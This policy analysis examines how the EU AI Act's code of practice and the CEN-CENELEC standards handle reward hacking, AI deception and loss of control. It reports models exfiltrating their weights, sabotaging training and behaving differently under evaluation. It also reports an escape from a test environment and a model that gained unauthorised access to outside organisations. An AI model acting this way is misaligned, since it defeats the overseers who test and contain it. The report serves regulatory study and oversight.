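Under the code's security rules on insider threats, companies must also guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages training. Required measures include isolating models in restricted environments and checking training data for tampering. The Institute for Security and Technology had proposed that NIST treat AI models as possible insiders, and the EU's drafters adopted the same idea.

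The code still gives companies considerable discretion. A company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them. It must bring in independent evaluators unless it has looked for qualified ones and found none, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already judged safe.

This last exemption fits capabilities better than propensities. To use it, a company must show that the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and that the company knows of no difference in propensities that would materially raise the risk. A slightly weaker model that is more inclined to deceive could qualify if nobody had noticed the inclination. The company must also have no other reasonable grounds for concern, but it would usually discover such grounds through testing.

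Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research include the code and California's SB 53 among recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. The code's legal effect is limited, because following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, and a company that does not sign must still meet the same legal duties in some other way.

### Signatures

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties on loss of control, and not the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

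Most of the leading developers outside China thus agreed to assess a risk that NIST had left off its list a year before. Their agreement shows that they could accept the wording, which may have matched what some of them were already doing, as Hugging Face had suspected.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said on 9 October that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that one subject was security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech five days later, Virkkunen also mentioned outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

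She did not name the companies, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the AI Office had judged the documents they first supplied voluntarily insufficient. The requests followed both the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

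A case would test how far the Act applies to work inside a laboratory. Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research activities, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can intervene. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission can argue that companies have duties before release, because Article 55 covers systemic risks arising from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add little if duties began only at release. The code supports this reading, since signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out. But the code is only a means of complying with the Act and cannot extend it. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission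 would find a signatory's promise to contain its models hard to enforce at the stage when an escape first becomes possible.

It is also uncertain whether the Commission would describe the incidents as loss of control. Under the final definition, loss of control means that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is hard to describe as reliably directed, even if its developer can still turn it off. The Commission could avoid the issue by treating the incidents as cybersecurity failures, which fall under a separate duty in Article 55.

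## CEN-CENELEC standards for high-risk AI systems

The code of practice covers general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants or ranks emergency patients, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing. JTC 21 never names misspecification, deception by an AI system or loss of control in the freely available parts of its drafts. It does define the terms a company would have to use to record such a problem, and these terms suit misspecification much better than deception.

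### The Commission's request

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. Its current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, which was less than ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the "delayed preparation of standards".

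The Commission told JTC 21 to follow the New Legislative Framework, the common rules behind EU laws on products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Under these laws, a manufacturer looks for ways its product could hurt someone and reduces the danger before selling it. Some high-risk AI systems are parts of such products, and the Commission wanted the AI standards to be consistent with those that makers of those products already use. It asked for standards that reduce risks arising from the design and development of AI systems "in view of their intended purpose".

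A badly chosen objective is a design fault, so it fits that description even when nobody is malicious. This is an advantage over NIST's misuse drafts, which did not cover harm without an attacker.

The passage on accuracy leaves even more room to address misspecification. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A system that scores well on a proxy measure but fails at the task itself would be inaccurate by this definition.

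### From hazard to harm

JTC 21 defines the basic terms in its draft on risk management, prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The definitions below come from iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the retailer's free sample of the May 2026 draft. In an invented example, a company sells software that ranks patients in an emergency department, with the stated purpose of putting the most urgent cases first. Urgency is hard to score automatically, so the developers rewarded the software for keeping the average wait short. It learned to favour patients with minor complaints, because doctors can treat them quickly.

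| Term | Meaning in the draft | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A "potential source of harm" | A ranking that favours patients who are quick to treat |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | On a busy night, a man with chest pain waits behind six sprained ankles |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights | Doctors reach him too late to prevent damage to his heart |
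| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How often such delays happen, and how badly they injure people |

Most of these definitions come from an ISO/IEC guide on safety. JTC 21 added fundamental rights to the definition of harm and moved damage to property and the environment into a note, where it counts only if it can affect people's health or rights.

The company would then reduce the risk. According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, the standard puts safe design first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last. The company should therefore try to replace the objective before adding an alarm for patients with chest pain, and rely on a warning to nurses only if neither would work.

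So far the method works well. It would catch the problem even if the company had declared short waits to be the software's purpose, because the man's injury would still count as harm although the software was doing exactly what it was for. NIST's main framework is weaker here, since it does not address whether the objective was a good one.

However, the training objective comes one step before the chain starts. The company could record "wrong ranking" as the hazard, add the alarm and never ask why the ranking was wrong. The software might then push back patients with another serious condition that the alarm does not recognise. JTC 21 discusses causes in its notes on the word "hazard", but only cyber threats and vulnerabilities. A later clause, on identifying a system's characteristics related to risks, would be a natural place to cover the training objective, but the free sample ends before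 that clause.

Deception fits the method less well. Suppose the software learned to rank patients by urgency only when their records looked like test data. Nobody would be harmed during the test, so the company would estimate a low probability of harm. The method covers the injuries that would follow, but everything else in it depends on that estimate, which the deception would make too low.

Loss of control is not a harm under these definitions either. Ignoring an instruction to stop would be a hazard as long as somebody could get hurt. Passive loss of control is harder to record. A hospital might come to depend on the software until no doctor could overrule it, without any injury that a risk manager could trace to the change. The company could perhaps argue that this interferes with patients' rights, but following the chain from hazard to harm would not prompt it to look for the problem.

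### How prEN 18228 changed

BSI, Britain's standards body, has published the original proposal for the standard on its website as *AI Risk Management*. The proposal was considerably broader than the draft that went to public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | Proposal | May 2026 draft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | People and organisations that provide, use or are affected by AI | Organisations that provide AI systems | Narrowed |
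| Risks | To health, safety and rights, with effects on individuals, organisations, the market and society | To health, safety and fundamental rights | Narrowed |
| Checklists of AI risk sources, harms and countermeasures | Part of the standard | Absent, with a separate report planned | Moved |

JTC 21's reasons are known for two of the three changes. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), produced with a JTC 21 task group, reports that the committee was reviewing the scope to make clear whom the standard applied to. It also reports that the working group had set aside contributions to a risk catalogue "in order to expedite" the standard and would return to them in 2026.

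No such explanation exists for removing the market and society from the scope. The new wording matches the three interests the Act protects in its rules on risk management, so the committee may have been following the law. The loss is also partial, because a note says interference with rights can be "societal or economic". Still, the old scope gave a company more reason to think about a whole profession handing its decisions to AI.

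The checklists matter most for the concepts this report follows. One would expect a list of AI-specific risk sources to include reward hacking, and a company that had never heard of it might learn of it there. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) shows that researchers were already compiling such lists for general-purpose AI. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed the checklist as a separate technical report, still under development and without a number.

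The checklists lost no legal force in the move, because the proposal had always described them as "an informational resource". But a company can now follow the standard and gain the presumption of conformity without reading the report. The reason for the move was speed, so it isn't evidence that the committee objected to any of the listed risks.

Annex A remains in the standard. It is a single table of about five pages that links examples of hazards to risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. The annex is only informative, and its title does not mention countermeasures. The free previews leave out the table's entries, and *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue page from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft from €173.40. Until someone publishes an account of the table, readers cannot tell from public sources whether its examples include a misspecified objective.

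### The second edition of the draft

The enquiry on prEN 18228 opened on 7 May 2026. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from Serbia's standards body ISS, records a 12-week ballot, which would have ended on 30 July. In Germany, DIN issued the draft again in September and held a public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November. Neither CEN nor DIN has published a reason for the later dates. CEN may have extended or restarted the ballot, or DIN may have run a national consultation on a different timetable.

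DIN most likely reissued the draft in September to add a German translation. The May edition, which DIN has since withdrawn, was in English only, while the September edition is in German and English. DIN lists both as prEN 18228:2026 with the same abstract and does not mark the underlying European draft as withdrawn. Their contents pages show the same twelve clauses and the same annexes in the same order. Individual clauses could contain corrections, but there is no sign that JTC 21 rewrote the text or added a subject.

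No result of the enquiry was public by early December 2026. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date.

### The note on the "state of the art"

Under the draft, a provider must consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when it decides whether a system is fit to sell. JTC 21 explains in a note that this does not necessarily include the "latest scientific research still in an experimental stage" or research without enough technological maturity. The same words appear in the Commission's request, made almost a year earlier. The committee clearly copied them, so the note is poor evidence of what its members thought about AI safety research.

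The European definition resembles NIST's exclusion of "speculative risks", but NIST used its rule to leave risks off a list, whereas the European definition concerns what products and methods can technically do at a given time. According to VDE's account of Article 9, providers must still identify all known and foreseeable risks. A company could therefore cite the note to explain why it did not use an experimental test for deception, but not to justify ignoring deception it had already seen in its own system.

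How much the note protects a company depends on the concept. It would be hard to defend calling reward hacking experimental, since a published ISO/IEC report includes it with two remedies and OpenAI has withdrawn a product because of a badly chosen training signal. Tests for deception are less clear-cut. Signatories of the code of practice have agreed to test their models in ways that reduce the risk of deception, but a practice shared by a few very large developers may not yet be "generally" accepted among companies that make hospital software. Methods for reading a model's goals from its internal workings are even further from general acceptance.

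The note is sensible because, without it, a small manufacturer might have to follow every new paper and could never be sure it had done enough. The Commission also left room for newer methods, since "does not necessarily imply" does not forbid them.

Inclusion in a standard is one of the ways a method becomes generally accepted, so if JTC 21 waits for acceptance and companies wait for JTC 21, a useful test could stay experimental for years. Immature science can also count against a company, since VDE says companies may not sell a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But JTC 21 lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk and specifies no levels, so a provider that cannot measure a risk has some freedom to decide that it does not matter much.

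### Where human oversight went

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the risk draft refers readers to another draft, "prEN 18229-1", on "Logging, transparency and human oversight". But the version of prEN 18229-1 that went to enquiry three weeks later, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging, and oversight had moved to a new Part 3.

| Date | Event | Place of human oversight |
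|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A comment period on Part 1 closes | Part 1, with logging and transparency |
| Early 2026 | JTC 21 sends Part 1 to the Commission for a check | Part 1, with logging and transparency |
| March 2026 | Serbia registers a new Part 3 | Part 3, with transparency |
| 7 May 2026 | The risk draft goes to enquiry | Part 1, according to its reference |
| 28 May 2026 | Part 1 goes to enquiry, on logging alone | No longer in Part 1 |
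| 29 May 2026 | Germany registers Part 3 | Part 3, on its own |
| August 2026 | The draft of Part 3 goes on sale in Germany | Part 3, on its own |

An ISS record describes the early scope. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records an intermediate step, in which Part 3 covered both oversight and transparency. In DIN's later *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 3 covers only oversight. Transparency is now Part 2, according to Portail Qualité. DIN ran the German enquiry on Part 3 until 7 October.

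Human oversight was therefore moved rather than dropped. JTC 21 split the combined draft after sending it to the Commission, and has given no public reason. The Commission had found so many problems in the cybersecurity draft that the drafters began rewriting it, and it may have asked for changes to the combined draft too. Or the committee may have wanted to send out the logging clauses, which were ready, without waiting for the rest.

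The outdated reference in the risk draft affects what the standard requires. JTC 21 lists prEN 18229-1 among the draft's normative references, so some or all of that document's content counts as requirements of the risk standard. A company that followed the reference literally would find rules for keeping logs but none for letting a doctor overrule the software. The correction is one line long and has to be made before publication.

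The two drafts also differ on which threats count as hazards. The risk draft notes that cyber threats "can be hazards". The logging draft cites the same definition, but under its note, threats to the AI system are hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. Different working groups wrote the two drafts, and the December newsletter reports that JTC 21 had expected such inconsistencies.

Accuracy and robustness may also have been dropped in the renumbering. They were the subject of Part 2 until early 2026, but Portail Qualité's July list has no entry for them, though it covers only "major" projects. The fate of that draft matters here because the Commission's definition of accuracy offered the best chance of covering misspecification.

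Part 1 is of some use on loss of control. CEN defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that this includes an expected change "which does not occur". If an operator tells a system to stop and it carries on, the missing stop is therefore an event that the system could log. ISO/IEC's definition of failure would not cover a system that could stop but did not. The provider still has to decide which events to record, based largely on the hazardous situations it has identified, so one that never considered disobedience might not log it.

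### Decisions on ISO/IEC texts

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting more international standards. The Commission allows this only where a text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and protection of fundamental rights. This condition is hard to meet for risk management because ISO's general approach deals with risks to an organisation's own objectives. By contrast, JTC 21 states that prEN 18228 is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

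Two recent decisions show how the condition works:

- **ISO/IEC 42001**, on AI management systems, went to a European enquiry in November 2025 for direct adoption. But ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains that it is not meant to become a harmonised standard under the Act, as it does not cover all the Act's quality management requirements. A company can follow it and gain no presumption of conformity.
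- **ISO/IEC 24970**, on logging, is a joint project under ISO/IEC's lead. If the Commission approves, it should support at least part of the Act's rules on record-keeping.

Wording on misspecification, deception or loss of control in an ISO/IEC text does not automatically have legal effect for European companies. Somebody in JTC 21 would have to propose the TR 5469 passage on reward hacking again. Likewise, ISO/IEC's narrow definition of controllability could not become the European test of human oversight without further discussion.

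### The accelerated procedure and EN 18286

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures, hoping to have the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard that passed its enquiry vote would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would leave the enquiry comments for the next version.

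The usual condition for skipping that vote is that the committee has accepted no technical changes, and the October decision meets it by postponing them. If a national body votes for prEN 18228 and asks JTC 21 to add a misspecified objective to Annex A, the request is postponed if the overall vote is positive, even if every other member agrees with it. On a strict reading, the correction of the reference to human oversight is also postponed, unless CEN treats it as editorial.

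One argument for accepting this is that companies need the standards well before the rules on high-risk systems apply, from December 2027, and JTC 21 has promised to start on the next version immediately after publication. But the first version could confer the presumption of conformity until JTC 21 has written the second and put it through another enquiry, and the Commission has cited it. In the meantime, a concept missing from the first version would have no effect on the companies that relied on that version.

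The procedure did not work as planned the first time it was used. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went to enquiry soon after the decision. ETUC reports that it failed both approval criteria, because too few national members voted in favour and those members represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry drew 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 for members who wanted an answer reconsidered.

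By May, CEN was calling the text "FprEN 18286", its label for a draft at the formal vote. The shortcut therefore did not apply, and the committee dealt with the comments before publication. National bodies that voted against prEN 18286 helped to get everyone's comments considered straight away, while a positive vote would have postponed them. This creates an awkward incentive, because a country that feels strongly about a missing risk may now do better to vote no than to vote yes and explain what it wants.

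CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it was the first published in support of the Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, identifies the citing measure as Implementing Decision 2026/2274 and reports that the standard applies from 14 October 2026.

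Following EN 18286 now gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work, including its procedures, documentation and division of responsibilities. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC welcomes stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". ANEC is referring to consumer protection, not to models that mislead their testers.

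If the company with the triage software followed EN 18286, it would have a procedure for approving the training objective, a named person responsible for it and a complete record of the decision to reward short waits. The risk management standard, which is still a draft, will determine whether anyone has to ask if short waits were the right thing to reward.

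## Who takes part in drafting, and how far comments change texts

Outsiders know how many comments CEN received on prEN 18286, but not who wrote them. CEN and CENELEC also publish no list of JTC 21's members. Their code of conduct bars participants who pass on unofficial information from revealing other participants' identity or affiliation without consent.

### Participation in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count JTC 21's members for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles linked to it, and found 143 people. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society. The remaining 29 fit none of these groups.

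The European Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the count missed over a quarter of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm everyone's claim to be a member. It saw no reason to think self-reporting favoured any group, but self-reporting may have inflated the consultants' share, because consultants need to advertise their expertise and civil servants mostly do not.

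The figures are also weaker evidence about the largest technology companies than the headlines implied. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, repeated the 55% figure for Euronews, but that figure covers every company and consultancy, including makers of medical devices. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American companies, as many as represented civil society.

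Large companies can also join the national standards body of every country where they have a branch, an advantage that doesn't show up in a headcount. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from one company support each other while representing different countries.

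National committees matter because the national bodies cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found a similar balance in the three committees it examined. For these it used published membership lists, which are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
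| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | No figure | Fewer organisations than Philips had branches |

Not every committee member helps to draft. An officer in one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the drafting and at most five write the text.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. A year later, however, it cited results from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

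Both accounts could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count are not classed as industry, the industry share falls from 55% to 38%. The questionnaire results are on the committee's internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or how they chose a category.

For misspecification, deception and loss of control, which civil society groups take part may matter more than what share of participants they make up. The Commission names 5Rights (children's rights), Equinet (equality) and Algorithm Audit (algorithmic bias) among the active groups. More seats for such groups would probably improve the rules on discrimination, but would not by themselves bring in anyone who would propose a clause on reward hacking.

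Some smaller interests also hold influential posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group for the risk management standard, and ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads the task group on inclusiveness. But Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the national committee's agreed position, but usually has considerable influence in forming it.

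Commenters are easier to count at NIST, which identifies who wrote each of the eighty or so letters on its generative AI profile. The number of letters doesn't show how many interests they represent, since a letter may come from one private citizen or from a trade association writing for hundreds of companies.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, one from 2016 that treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and one from 2024 that found an overriding public interest in access to them.

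The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She asked the Commission 13 questions in her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for the content or the process, and she thought this was hard to reconcile with the case law.

The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it monitors the process closely but does not write the standards. It had no record of the experts' employers, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions never become part of EU law. On this argument, the comments on the draft of EN 18286 are not part of EU law, although the standard now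 is. The Commission also said that releasing drafts, minutes and contributions would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude any company that provides AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy that rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since a company's engineer could disclose her employer and stay on the committee. The Commission said about disclosure only that somebody would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

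In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote that the court had not decided whether the public interest in access covers agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss what the Commission could legally require.

The case ended on 25 November. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so for now the decision has not made it easier for researchers to find out why JTC 21 rejected a comment.

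### Research on whether comments change rules

US federal agencies leave a much better record, because they publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006) used this record to study business influence on over 30 rules, which drew almost 1,700 comments, from 1994 to 2001. They compared whether commenters wanted more or less regulation with the direction in which each rule moved. Business commenters influenced the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had not found this pattern.

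The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee also found, in *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (2006), that agencies often change rules in the direction that commenters want. Her *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) analysed 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that commenters had less influence when Congress was paying attention to a rule, but that the president's attention had no such effect.

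Interest groups can still influence a rule after the comment period by lobbying the White House budget office, which reviews many rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes. A change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

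*Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings, while the groups the rules were meant to protect sent only a few general comments. These findings measure participation rather than influence, but an agency is unlikely to adopt a detailed proposal that no one has submitted.

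Two studies that used computer text analysis give a less one-sided picture. Maraam Dwidar found that US agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of diverse organisations, as she explains in the Niskanen Center interview *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) uses the wording of consultation submissions and Commission texts on 56 policy issues to estimate whether proposals moved towards each group's position. Groups did better when their whole side of an issue supplied more information and had more economic power and public support. A well-argued letter from one small research group would therefore usually be less likely to change a text than the same argument from several kinds of organisation.

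These findings apply only partly to AI standards. US agencies must answer significant comments on proposed rules or risk losing in court, but NIST has no such duty for its voluntary frameworks. A scale from less to more regulation also misses much of what changes in a text. If NIST deleted "mis-specification of goals" and added a page on data quality, a coder might record more regulation overall. Companies also want different things. Hugging Face objected to listing loss of control in the EU code of practice, but most of the leading developers later signed the code.

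Business influence is therefore a reasonable suspicion to start with, but it doesn't explain any particular deletion.

### Coding one objection against one change

*Bias baked in* describes a dispute over ISO/IEC's definition of risk, which concerns an organisation's own objectives. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". Experts in JTC 21 challenged it, and the committee's draft on risk management does not use it.

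| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the objectors want? | A definition that companies could not use to offset people's rights against profit |
| What changed? | Risk to an organisation's objectives became risk of harm to people |
| Do the two match in direction? | Yes, both are stricter |
| Did the new wording come from the objectors? | Probably not, as the AI Act already defined risk this way |
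| Who else wanted the change? | The Commission, which decides whether to cite the standard |
| Result | A match, with a strong rival explanation |

On Yackee and Yackee's measure, this would count as a success for the objectors. But JTC 21 would probably have had to change the definition anyway, because the Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable partly for its understanding of risk. The objection may still have mattered by drawing attention to the conflict, since the same expert says nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21. A careful coder would record the match between the objection and the change separately from the rival explanation, and would not give the objectors full credit.

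A match between a comment and the text can mislead, because the drafters may already have agreed with the commenter or the decisive conversation may have left no public record. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and sent back comments. These may have been the most influential comments of all, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but outsiders cannot read them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, described a similar problem with company lobbying. Even a complete set of comment letters would not capture this lobbying, which he said settles matters "before it comes to the table".

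Several letters may also share one source. If seven experts with the same manager each send a comment through a different national body, a coder sees broad international support. A computer can easily find identical sentences, but a shared employer or funder is harder to find, particularly when consultants need not name their clients. A coder can also wrongly link two groups that use the same phrase only because both took it from a well-known report. The EU's negotiators took their wording on alignment from such a report.

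Commenters choose their requests partly by what they think they can win. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, points out that groups may campaign where they already expect to succeed, in which case their success is weak evidence that the campaign worked. The same selection can happen within a single letter. Barrett and colleagues, for example, saved objectives specification for later versions of NIST's framework. A coder who compared only their immediate requests with the final text would miss the concept that matters most here. Metzinger's account of the expert group's red lines is valuable because it covers proposals that such a comparison could also miss, as they may have disappeared before there was a public draft.

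### The case for expert consensus

The Commission and the standards bodies make a serious case for relying on company experts. Turning a legal duty into a test takes people who have built such systems, and most of them work for companies. Companies will also be the main users of the standards, and a standard they could not follow would protect nobody. The Commission adds that more civil society experts take part than in other areas of product safety, and it pays for some of their work. For standardisation on all subjects, it gives an average of €366,000 a year to ETUC and €1.37 million a year to ANEC, the consumer group.

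The defenders also point to checks outside the committee. Besides the Commission's review, member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. Anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment during a public enquiry without joining a national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, also released a progress "dashboard" in 2024, a step he called "highly unusual" for a standardisation committee.

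There is some evidence that these checks work. According to the expert who described the dispute over risk, large American companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis of the European quality management standard, but did not get it. Hallensleben agreed that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act "do not fit together very well", because the standard is about organisations and the Act is about products. However, the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected, without offering proof, that delay was the aim.

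The critics' best reply is that the checks only compare a standard with the law. They worked for the definition of risk because the Act contains one. The Act's articles on high-risk systems do not mention misspecification or deception by a system, so a reviewer would have little ground for rejecting a standard that left them out. The Commission's checklist even favours some omissions, because it requires clear requirements and reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. These criteria are sensible, but a stop button would meet them much more easily than a test for whether a system behaves differently under evaluation.

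How misspecification, deception and loss of control fare depends heavily on who is in the working group while the text is still open. The accelerated procedure made that group smaller for the most delayed drafts. ETUC reports that some members objected and that the chair drew up a plan to take account of their concerns. The full working groups still see the text and make final comments, but a newcomer with an idea about reward hacking would have to persuade people who had nearly finished the draft.
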